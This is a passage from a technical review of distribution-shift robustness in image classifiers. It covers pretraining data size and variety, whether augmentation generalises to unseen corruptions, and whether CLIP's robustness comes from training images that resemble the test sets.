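Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran their most striking experiment on hair colour in CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A CLIP model fine-tuned on the full dataset did about as badly on its worst group as models trained from scratch with the same overall accuracy. The team then built a set of just 64 images, all of women, by pairing each photograph with a copy edited to change only the hair colour. Fine-tuning on those 64 images produced a model that was accurate and robust, even for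 men. Pretraining had already supplied the variety, so the fine-tuning data only had to be unbiased. Networks trained from scratch on the edited pairs also became more robust, but they needed many more images to come near the same accuracy.

### How much pretraining data, and of what kind

Andreassen and colleagues found that larger and more varied pretraining sets gave higher peaks of robustness, but their datasets differed in both size and variety. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) varied size and variety separately. They pretrained networks on selected subsets of ImageNet or of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. They then fine-tuned the networks on iWildCam's 129,000 images and tested them on images from new cameras. Earlier work had shown that ImageNet pretraining is unusually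 helpful for this task.

Quantity mattered most. Pretraining on 5,000 images gave about the same effective robustness as no pretraining. With 25,000, a fifth of the size of the fine-tuning set, the networks were already much more robust, and larger sets helped further. Variety made surprisingly little difference:

- With the total fixed at 60,000 images, four times as many classes with a quarter of the images each gave the same robustness. The result was the same with 300,000 images.
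- Drawing the images of each class from more subclasses, such as more breeds of dog, had no effect.
- Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 broader ones cost a little robustness. Even with only five classes, the networks were more robust than those trained from scratch.
- Pretraining on about 600,000 images of objects gave roughly the same robustness as pretraining on a similar number of animal images, although the target task consists entirely of animals.

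Pretraining on computer-generated fractals also helped, but less than pretraining on natural photographs, even with ten times as many fractals. Images from Stable Diffusion closed part of that gap. General visual pretraining seems to matter more here than pretraining on the target subject. These results come from a single target task, and mostly from ordinary supervised pretraining on at most about a million images, so they don't show that variety is unimportant for models trained on billions of web images.

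Pretraining on more data can even leave a model less robust after it is fine-tuned on a small dataset. Hwang and Cheung (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, fine-tuned pretrained models on small datasets and measured how much robustness they kept. CLIP models pretrained on LAION-2B, which has two billion captioned images, lost more robustness than models pretrained on smaller datasets and ended up less robust than them. The supervised models they tested did not collapse in this way. Methods designed to prevent forgetting reduced the loss, but the pretrained models were still less robust after fine-tuning than before.

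## Does augmentation help with changes it did not simulate?

AugMix, PRIME and similar methods raise accuracy on corruptions that aren't among their operations. Supporters conclude that varied augmentation teaches general tolerance. Sceptics think a network learns to tolerate only the changes it has seen and similar-looking ones. PRIME's colour maps, for example, make images grainy, so noisy test images aren't really new to a network trained with it. The answer matters because nobody can list in advance every change a camera will encounter.

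### Training on one kind of noise and testing on another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested whether training on one image distortion helps with others. They grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday classes, such as "dog" and "car", and trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions. Each network easily beat human observers on the distortion it had trained on, but the training helped only slightly with a few other distortions and reduced performance on some.

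Networks trained on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, performed close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The reverse was also true, although the two noises look similar to a person. Training on more kinds of distortion barely helped. Networks trained on eight distortions, including one of the two noises, scored 11% to 14% on the other. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained on the noise being tested scored above 70%.

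In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained models on all but one of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions at a time and tested them on the one left out. The effect varied widely by corruption. Compared with standard training, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 90.2% on impulse noise, which closely resembles salt-and-pepper noise, and from 67.7% to 93.4% on shot noise. It rose by less than a percentage point on fog and fell by about one on brightness.

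The strength of the noise probably explains much of the difference. The standard network in the second experiment still classified half of the noisy images correctly. Geirhos and colleagues used noise so strong that networks not trained on it did little better than chance, and they reduced the contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. The CIFAR-10 training set also still contained two other types of noise when one was left out. Training on similar noise therefore seems to help when the noise is moderate but not when it is severe.

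### Fine detail and broad patterns

Noise training can also make a network worse at handling other corruptions. Yin and colleagues explain this with Fourier analysis, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies form broad areas of light and shade, and high frequencies form fine detail. Networks can learn from either. In one experiment, networks reached over 50% accuracy on ImageNet from fine detail that people can hardly see, and over 30% from images that looked like blobs of colour.

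Most of a photograph's energy lies in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all of them. Noise therefore drowns out fine detail first, and a network trained on noisy images learns to rely on broad patterns. This should help with corruptions that damage fine detail, but hurt with fog and reduced contrast, which mostly change the broad patterns. To test the idea, they measured how much of a corruption c is high-frequency:

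‖H(c(x) − x)‖² / ‖c(x) − x‖²,

where c(x) − x is the change to the image and H is a filter that keeps only the highest frequencies. The larger this fraction, the more noise training tended to help. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The AutoAugment policy had no brightness or contrast operations.

| | Standard | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.2 | 74.3 | 77.3 |
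| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 58.0 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 50.7 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 65.3 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 56.6 |
| Average of 12 corruptions | 50.9 | 57.4 | 58.8 |

Noise training lowered accuracy by about ten points on fog and nine on contrast. AutoAugment has a similar average but lowered accuracy on only one of the 12 corruptions, zoom blur. This supports the case for varied augmentation, although AutoAugment's other colour operations may have exposed the network to changes that resemble fog.

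The frequency account doesn't hold for fog. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with added noise that had the same frequency profile as fog. If frequency were all that mattered, this should have helped, but the network's accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for standard training. They suggest that a network can't easily ignore low frequencies because photographs carry so much of their information there. Fog also fades the picture, which added noise doesn't imitate.

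Later work also suggests that frequency is too coarse a description of what a network learns to use or tolerate. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) searched for small sets of frequencies that were enough for a ResNet-50 to recognise a class, and found them for classes including zebras and container ships. The selected frequencies varied between searches, but the textures they left visible looked alike, so visual appearance may be a better description.

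### Measuring how similar two changes look

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, turned visual similarity into a measurement. They describe a change t by how far it moves an image's features on average:

F(t) = E[f(t(x)) − f(x)],

where f is the encoder of a network trained without the augmentations under study. The distance between an augmentation scheme A and a corruption C is

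d(A, C) = min over a of ‖F(a) − E over c of F(c)‖,

where a ranges over 100,000 random transformations from A, and c over random instances of C. They call this the minimal sample distance.

The measure uses the minimum distance because a few similar training images can be enough to keep error low. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on impulse noise and motion blur mixed in varying proportions. Error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. An average distance would have predicted this error poorly, because it would have risen steadily as the share of impulse noise fell.

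They then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks generally made fewer errors when the augmentation was more similar to the corruption. Some similarities are easy to miss. For example, blending an image with copies of itself shifted sideways looks like motion blur, and solarising inserts bright pixels much as impulse noise does. Excluding ImageNet-C's own corruptions from an augmentation method, as AugMix does, therefore doesn't ensure that the test corruptions are unfamiliar to the network.

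### Results on dissimilar corruptions

To make a less familiar test, Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, includes sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with standard training made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, and chose the corruptions before seeing how the augmentation methods performed.

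The table shows errors in per cent. The last column compares each method's improvement on the two sets, relative to standard training. Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square of the image, and "learned noise" is Rusak and colleagues' adaptive method.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
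| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| Learned noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix score almost the same on ImageNet-C, but AugMix keeps most of its improvement on the new corruptions, while Patch Gaussian keeps very little. The new corruptions aren't simply harder, because models that didn't get their robustness mainly from augmentation showed no consistent loss.

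The remaining improvements are uneven. Much of the benefit comes from a corruption that scatters dark pixels over the image, which closely resembles impulse noise. Without that corruption and the checkerboard, standard training has an error of 57.4%, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have almost the same error, and AugMix reaches 54.3%. DeepAugment with AugMix still does much better, at 49.8%, but most of that advantage comes from two corruptions made of regular waves. On bright sparkles, DeepAugment with AugMix is slightly worse than standard training.

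Augmentation looks better in more recent results. In the 2026 comparison by Yang and colleagues, several methods improved at least as much on ImageNet-C-bar as on ImageNet-C. The table gives their mean corruption errors (lower is better) for ResNet-50. The last column covers the depth-aware fog, blur and other distortions from *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | 3D corruptions |
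|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 |
| Label smoothing | 75.2 | 77.1 | 72.1 |
| AugMix | 72.8 | 74.8 | 70.3 |
| Mixup | 71.7 | 71.4 | 70.1 |
| TrivialAugment | 70.3 | 75.5 | 67.5 |
| 600-pass recipe | 66.5 | 66.1 | 62.3 |

TrivialAugment's results match the sceptics' prediction. It improves by 6.4 points on ImageNet-C and 5.7 on the 3D corruptions, which mostly resemble those in ImageNet-C, but by only 3.9 on ImageNet-C-bar. Mixup does the opposite, improving by 5.0 points on ImageNet-C and 8.0 on ImageNet-C-bar.

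Some of these improvements may not come from altered images. Label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less certain of each label without changing the images, yet it improves the ImageNet-C-bar score by 2.3 points, half as much as AugMix. Mixup also softens the labels, and the 600-pass recipe raises clean accuracy by five points, so these effects may account for part of their improvements. The table shows that current training recipes help with unfamiliar corruptions, but not that varied images are the reason.

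### From altered images to new photographs

The disagreement is greater for natural shifts. In 2020, Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts transferred little to natural ones. Among non-standard models, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the new photographs in ImageNetV2.

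Training a ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix raised its average accuracy on corrupted images by almost 17 points, from 41.6% to 58.3%. But its effective robustness on the new photographs in ImageNetV2 rose by only 0.7 points, from −0.8 to −0.1.

Training on a corruption may not make a network more robust on other data, even when robustness to that corruption is correlated with robustness on that data. Robustness to brightness changes had a correlation of 0.56 with robustness on ImageNetV2 in one version of the test, yet a network trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.3 points.

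Larger and more varied training sets were the main exception to the lack of progress, but they helped only a little. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 2.1 points, for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes. Networks trained on a billion Instagram photographs reached about 1.5 points, and one trained on 300 million Google images reached 1.1. Another network trained on those Google images was slightly below the baseline. Training on smaller random subsets of ImageNet made networks less accurate but left effective robustness unchanged. These figures are from 2020. A year later, CLIP exceeded the baseline by more than five points.

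Hendrycks and colleagues responded with ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered a ResNet-50's error on this set from 63.9% to 53.2%, while pretraining on about ten times as many images lowered it only to 62.8%. Pretraining did better on ImageNet-A, the set of difficult photographs, with 11.4% accuracy compared with 3.9% for the two augmentations. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no single method helps with every shift, but that synthetic tests can still predict performance on some natural shifts.

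Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and DeepAugment to their comparison and largely confirmed the result. The same ResNet-50 had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, but none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Some models trained on extra data scored higher on ImageNet-R, up to 29.1 points, though their training images may have included paintings and sketches.

The two groups therefore disagree less about the measurements than about what to infer from them. Mintun and colleagues suggest that augmentation helps with a natural shift when the two look alike, which would explain the results fairly well. DeepAugment distorts textures and colours, which also differ in paintings and toys. ObjectNet changes the viewpoint and background, which DeepAugment leaves mostly intact. The explanation also fits the correlations with corruption robustness, which were 0.5 and 0.6 for two sets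 of video frames, possibly because video often contains blur and compression, but 0.06 for ObjectNet. Nobody has measured the distances for these natural shifts, however, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Suppressing one spurious feature and strengthening another

Noise training weakens a network's use of fine detail and makes it depend more on broad patterns. Similarly, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found that methods designed to suppress one spurious feature could increase reliance on another. Li and colleagues tested this on UrbanCars, a dataset they built in which both the background and an object next to the car predict the label. They also found that nearly all modern vision models use watermarks as a clue. To avoid shifting reliance between features, they propose combining several final layers, but each layer learns from an augmentation aimed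 at a known feature.

As late as 2025, *MiMu* (2025), which describes a method for reducing reliance on several such features, listed their interaction as an open question. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an answer for a simple linear model. Each feature has a strength, and augmentation that randomises a spurious feature removes it from the decision. For images whose true feature is intact, the classifier is right when

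s₀ + Σ (spurious features that agree with the label) − Σ (those that disagree) > 0,

where s₀ is the strength of the true feature and the sums run over the strengths of the spurious features that augmentation doesn't cover.

Suppose the bird has strength 2, the background 3 and a watermark 2. For a bird on the wrong background but with the usual watermark, the total is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, which is positive, so the classifier is right. If augmentation randomises the watermark, it no longer happens to offset the background, so the total falls to 2 − 3 = −1 and the classifier is wrong. When both features mislead, the same augmentation raises the total from −3 to −1. In this model, randomising more features never hurts the worst group, but it can hurt others.

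Alavi tested this with photographs of birds on land and water backgrounds, some with a watermark. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on photographs where only the background was wrong for the bird, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%. Randomising both the watermark and the background raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

In a second experiment, Alavi tested whether randomising some features helps with others by adding eight artificial clues to pictures of cats and dogs and randomising four of them. Accuracy on images in which only the other four were misleading fell by 42.4 points on average. This is strong evidence against general tolerance in this setting, but the size of the effect is probably exaggerated because the clues were much easier to learn than the animals. The theory also offers a partial defence of augmentation, since it requires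 augmentation to cover only enough spurious features for the true feature to outweigh the rest.

### What would settle the question

The evidence so far favours the sceptics, although varied augmentation covers a wide family of changes. DeepAugment and AugMix also retain some benefit on corruptions that look quite different from the ones they simulate. To find out whether this benefit reflects general tolerance, researchers need tests that couldn't have influenced the training methods. ImageNet-C has been public since 2019 and ImageNet-C-bar since 2021, so both could have influenced newer methods. ImageNet-C comes with four spare corruptions for tuning, but Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the main 15. LAION-C, a newer set of unusual corruptions, is less familiar but is also public now.

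A fair test would train the networks before the test corruptions are designed. Researchers would train one architecture for the same number of passes with each augmentation method, include label smoothing as a control, and publish the weights. A second team that doesn't know the augmentations would then design new corruptions and make them equally difficult for a standard network. Plotting each method's improvement against the distance between its augmentation and each corruption would distinguish between the two views. If the improvement shrinks to the level of the control as the distance grows, augmentation helps only with corruptions similar to the changes it simulated. If the improvement levels off clearly above the control, some of the robustness is general.

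To test natural shifts, the second team could photograph the same objects in clear air and in real fog, with a steady and a moving camera, and from usual and unusual angles. It would then use software to add simulated fog and motion blur to the clear photographs. If an augmentation method helps with simulated fog but not with real fog, the simulation is too crude. If it helps with both but not with unusual angles, the sceptics are right about natural shifts too. The team should report each change separately, since an average can hide losses on some of them.

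## Do web-trained models generalise, or have they already seen the test conditions?

CLIP loses much less accuracy than ImageNet-trained classifiers on sketches, paintings and odd viewpoints. The generalisation explanation is that a network trained on varied web images learns the general appearance of, say, a lighthouse, and so can recognise one in conditions absent from its training data. The coverage explanation is that the web already contains sketches, paintings and photographs from odd viewpoints, so these test sets are a distribution shift for an ImageNet model but not for CLIP.

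Removing every sketch from CLIP's training data should hardly change its accuracy on sketches if it generalises, but should sharply reduce it if CLIP relies on having seen similar images. Testing CLIP on pictures altered in ways that almost never occur online could also distinguish the two explanations. The answer matters most to people whose images are rare on the web, such as pathologists, because CLIP's scores on sketches are a poor guide to its accuracy on their images if it relies on having seen similar ones.

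### Captions, prompts or images

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the choice of images, the captions, the prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains CLIP to match images with captions. Taori and colleagues had already ruled out the number of images in their random-subset experiments.

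To isolate the effect of the captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both labels and captions. ImageNet has only labels, but many of its photographs come from Flickr, which still had their titles, descriptions and tags. They recovered this text for 463,622 training images to create ImageNet-Captions. The text contains the class name for 94% of the images. They trained one network on the captions with CLIP's method and another on the labels with standard supervised training. On most natural shifts, both networks fell on the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under shift, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption-trained network from OpenAI's text encoder, which had learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

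The network trained on full captions reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, so this comparison assumes that the line continues to higher accuracies. In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP models trained on it do have effective robustness. They trained a network on these images without any text, by matching two augmented copies of the same picture, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection, and its effective robustness was similar.

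The prompts and the training loss contributed little to robustness. Some of the more than one hundred combinations of prompts and class names raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing in random guesses has the same effect, because a guessing classifier's accuracy doesn't fall under distribution shift. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet's images alone gave little or no effective robustness. The remaining explanation is the choice of training images. Captions help indirectly, because they let researchers train on varied images without paying anyone to label them.

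The conclusion that the images matter is consistent with both readings. They could matter because they are varied or because they resemble the tests.

### Mixing sources

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models separately on six web sources, using 5 to 15 million images from each. No source was best on every shift. Shutterstock, a stock-image site that also sells illustrations, gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch. RedCaps, mostly photographs posted on Reddit, gave the highest effective robustness on the household objects of ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, whose photographs resemble ImageNet's, all six sources gave the same linear relationship between ImageNet accuracy and ImageNetV2 accuracy.

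Mixing YFCC and the public LAION collection in equal parts didn't combine the strengths of the two sources. The resulting model's effective robustness was between those of models trained on either source alone, whether it used 15 million images or all 30 million. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models gave the same effective robustness as training on the mixture, so a team can predict the effect of adding a source without retraining on everything.

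A linear model with two classes reproduces the result. The training data give the classifier a direction θ, and each test set k has an ideal direction θₖ and a signal-to-noise ratio ρₖ. For large datasets, accuracy on test set k is

accₖ = Φ(c · ρₖ · cos(θₖ, θ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and c depends on the training data and the algorithm but not on the test set. Dividing one test set's score by the other's removes c:

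Φ⁻¹(acc₂) / Φ⁻¹(acc₁) = ρ₂ cos(θ₂, θ) / (ρ₁ cos(θ₁, θ)).

More data of the same kind therefore moves a model along a line whose slope depends on the kind of data. Suppose photographs and sketches are equally hard. Source A's direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the ideal direction for photographs and 0.2 with the ideal direction for sketches, which gives a slope of 0.25. Source B has an overlap of 0.6 with each, so its slope is 1. An equal mixture of the two sources has overlaps of 0.7 and 0.4, so its slope is 0.57, which is better than A's but worse than B's.

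This model defines robustness as the resemblance between training and test data, so the coverage reading is one of its assumptions and the model can't confirm it. The experiments still fit that reading, since each source seems to help most with shifts that resemble its contents. "Diluted" effective robustness need not mean lower accuracy, because a larger mixture can move a model further along its line.

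### An advantage on familiar images

The effective robustness measure may favour CLIP, because its usual baseline is accuracy on ImageNet's test set, which matches the training data of only some of the models. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, built a second baseline test set from YFCC images. YFCC-trained models looked more robust on ImageNetV2 when the baseline was ImageNet accuracy, but ImageNet-trained models mostly looked more robust when it was YFCC accuracy. A model has an advantage on images like its training images, and losing that advantage under shift makes it look less robust.

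Their remedy is to predict accuracy under shift from both ordinary scores:

logit(β) = w₁ logit(acc₁) + w₂ logit(acc₂) + b,

where β is the baseline, acc₁ and acc₂ are accuracies on the two ordinary test sets, and a regression over about a hundred models fits w₁, w₂ and b. The models then lie close to a plane instead of a line. The table gives average effective robustness in percentage points over four natural shifts.

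| Training images | ImageNet baseline only | Both baselines |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, in the comparison with LAION | −5.1 | 0.0 |
| LAION | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| YFCC | +2.6 | +0.8 |

The correction also worked for larger models that were not used in the fit. On ImageNetV2, public CLIP models trained on LAION were 4.7 points above the single baseline but only 0.4 points above the double baseline. This suggests that much of CLIP's apparent robustness to new photographs comes from the ImageNet models' advantage on ImageNet.

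The result is harder to interpret for sketches and paintings because the LAION test set, which Shi and colleagues sampled from LAION, probably contains some drawings. Holding accuracy on that set constant therefore partly controls for the ability to recognise drawings. An effective robustness of zero means that LAION models do about as well on sketches as one would expect from their accuracy on LAION's own mixture of images, which is roughly what the coverage reading predicts. They could still be better at sketches than ImageNet models. The method also requires public training data, so nobody can apply it directly to OpenAI's CLIP.

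### Deleting the closest images

A more direct test is to delete training images that closely resemble test images and train CLIP again. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images had near-duplicates among the about 400 million images in LAION-400M, while only 0.04% had near-duplicates in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy rose with similarity, from 35% on sketches whose closest LAION image was quite dissimilar to as much as 69% on sketches with a near-copy in LAION.

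Deleting only copies of the test images would leave many similar images in LAION, so they used ImageNet to set a cutoff. They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine between their CLIP features. For each test image, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet training image was. For example, if the closest ImageNet image to a sketched lighthouse had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION image whose similarity to the sketch was above 0.6. Afterwards, no test image had a closer match in LAION than in ImageNet.

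The base dataset consisted of 200 million LAION images, with redundant pictures already removed, plus ImageNet's training images. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of CLIP models trained from scratch on each version of this dataset.

| Images deleted for similarity to | Number deleted (millions) | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
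| ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Six test sets | 12.4 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

An ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14% on the sketches. The model trained without images that closely resemble the test sketches scored 44.8%, so those images account for only about five points of the 36-point lead held by the model trained with them.

The procedure deleted fewer than 300,000 images for each of ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, and scores hardly changed. LAION is no closer to the photographs in these test sets than ImageNet is, at least by this measure.

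Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out a gap in their own test. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, they removed similar sketches of dogs from the training data, but sketches of cats and chairs could stay. CLIP might learn what sketches generally look like from those, and what dogs look like from photographs.

### Deleting a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) later closed this gap in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They divided LAION into photographs, renditions and ambiguous pictures. They counted an image as a photograph if it preserved fine texture and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. After labelling 19,000 LAION images by hand, they trained classifiers to sort the rest, setting the thresholds so that 98% of the images accepted for each group belonged there. This yielded 57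 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because several of the rendition sets contained photographs and vice versa.

The next table gives average accuracy in per cent on the cleaned test sets. Each training set has 57 million images.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
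| Random selection from LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on them fell by more than half. The proportional drop was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so more photographs didn't close the gap. On shifted test sets that consist of photographs, the model trained only on photographs was as robust as models trained on all of LAION.

The two deletion experiments removed different things, which is why their results seem to contradict each other. When the later team ran its classifiers on the training set from the 2023 experiment, at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or more than 11 million, were renditions, compared with 7.9% before the deletions. CLIP evidently needs to be trained on many drawings of some kind, but they don't have to include near-copies of the test sketches, or even very similar sketches.

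The style-removal result may understate how much CLIP depends on renditions, because at 98% precision the set of 57 million "photographs" could still contain about a million other pictures. Some learning does transfer between styles, though. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to sets of photographs, models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

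### Sketches of classes never seen as sketches

Suppose a model has seen photographs of cats and dogs, but sketches only of cats. Recognising a sketched dog then requires it to combine two things that it learned separately, an ability called compositional generalisation. If a model's features were the sum of an object part and a style part, this would be easy:

f(sketched dog) = f(sketched cat) + f(photographed dog) − f(photographed cat).

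Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) proved in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that such additive features allow perfect generalisation from few combinations. In controlled experiments, networks developed these features when the training data covered many combinations, but adding more data alone wasn't enough. CLIP performed above chance but not perfectly, which suggests that its features only partly have this structure.

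Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested the idea with complete control over the styles. They combined ImageNet-Captions with pictures from DomainNet, which shows the same classes in six styles: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraws" (very simple line drawings). They kept the training sets similar in size and always tested on sketches of the same held-out classes. Every training set included photographs of these classes.

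| Training images | Accuracy on sketches of held-out classes (%) |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5 |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| The same, but with sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
| Photographs and all styles, with sketches of the held-out classes | 44.3 |

Training on paintings, clip art and other styles improved the model's performance on sketches, which is real generalisation to an unseen style. It closed about 43% of the gap between training on photographs alone and training on the right sketches. Adding suitable sketches of other classes closed about 70% of the gap.

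Surprisingly, the third row shows that training on some sketches made the model slightly worse at recognising new ones. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut. Because the training sketches showed only certain DomainNet classes, the model could learn that sketches always belong to those classes, which were also possible answers in the test. Consistent with this explanation, replacing those sketches with sketches of classes that were not possible answers raised accuracy by 8.8 points.

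Compositional generalisation failed for quickdraws, which are drawings made in a few strokes. A model trained on some quickdraw classes recognised 50.7% of new drawings of those classes, but only 1.7% of drawings of other classes. Removing the style names from the captions brought the final features of quickdraws closer to those of other styles but didn't improve accuracy. Inside the network, quickdraws still shared fewer features and neurons with the other styles. The model seems to have learned quickdraws as a separate task, so training on photographs of dogs didn't help it recognise a quickdraw of a dog.

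These results offer a good explanation for the 2023 deletion experiment. Its training set still held many sketches, along with paintings and other renditions, so it resembled the condition that reached 36.9%. Kempf and colleagues propose this explanation but note that other factors could contribute. Their main experiments used only about half a million images, though training sets of up to about 10 million gave consistent results.

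*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) reports a related failure in a different kind of model, which joins a separately trained image encoder to a language model through a small adapter. If the adapter's training pairs include no zebras, the combined model fails to recognise zebras, even when the encoder and the language model have each learned the concept.

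Kempf and colleagues disagree with Fang and colleagues about the value of captions. When they trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of styles, robustness again rose with the number of styles, but CLIP was consistently more robust. They suggest that richer captions may be the reason. In experiments with 100 classes, however, Feuer and colleagues found that networks trained on labels were more robust than those trained on captions once the dataset was large enough.

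The difference in training data may explain part of the disagreement. ImageNet-Captions consists almost entirely of photographs, so its captions contain little information about style. Some captions in the DomainNet experiments do name the style, and "a sketch of a dog" could help a network separate the object from how it was drawn in a way that the label "dog" can't. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but all three groups agree that the choice of images has a large effect.

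### Distortions that are rare on the web

Researchers can test generalisation without retraining a model if they use data unlike what is already on the web. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that CLIP has probably seen most of the styles in existing benchmarks, and that fair tests need unfamiliar data. ImageNet-C has the same problem, since web photographs are often blurred, noisy or heavily compressed.

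Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six artificial distortions to replace it:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each of which is another picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts horizontal strips and colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers pastes patches of other images over it.
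- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Each distortion has five strengths, and the task is to choose among 16 broad classes such as "dog" or "boat". Li and colleagues tested 58 models, along with 19 people who made 11,400 judgements in a darkened laboratory. The participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class.

The best models matched or beat the best people. The two were about equal on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, although people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. On the other three distortions, the best model was far ahead. By contrast, in 2018 Geirhos and colleagues had found that networks performed close to chance on types of noise missing from their training. But the new models made different mistakes from people. Agreement between their errors ranged from 0 to 0.4, where 0 means no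 more overlap than chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same images. Li and colleagues think the models probably use background pixels, among other clues.

A low score could also mean that a distortion had made the object unrecognisable. To check this, the researchers took one large model that had been pretrained on LAION-2B and then trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on images with the same six distortions. The table shows its accuracy in per cent.

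| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |

The distorted pictures clearly retain enough information to classify most of them. Without training on the distortions, the model averaged 57% accuracy, far above the chance rate of about 6%, so it tolerates unfamiliar distortions to a considerable degree. With that training, it averaged 88%. Based on this control, including the distortions in training adds an estimated 30 points or so.

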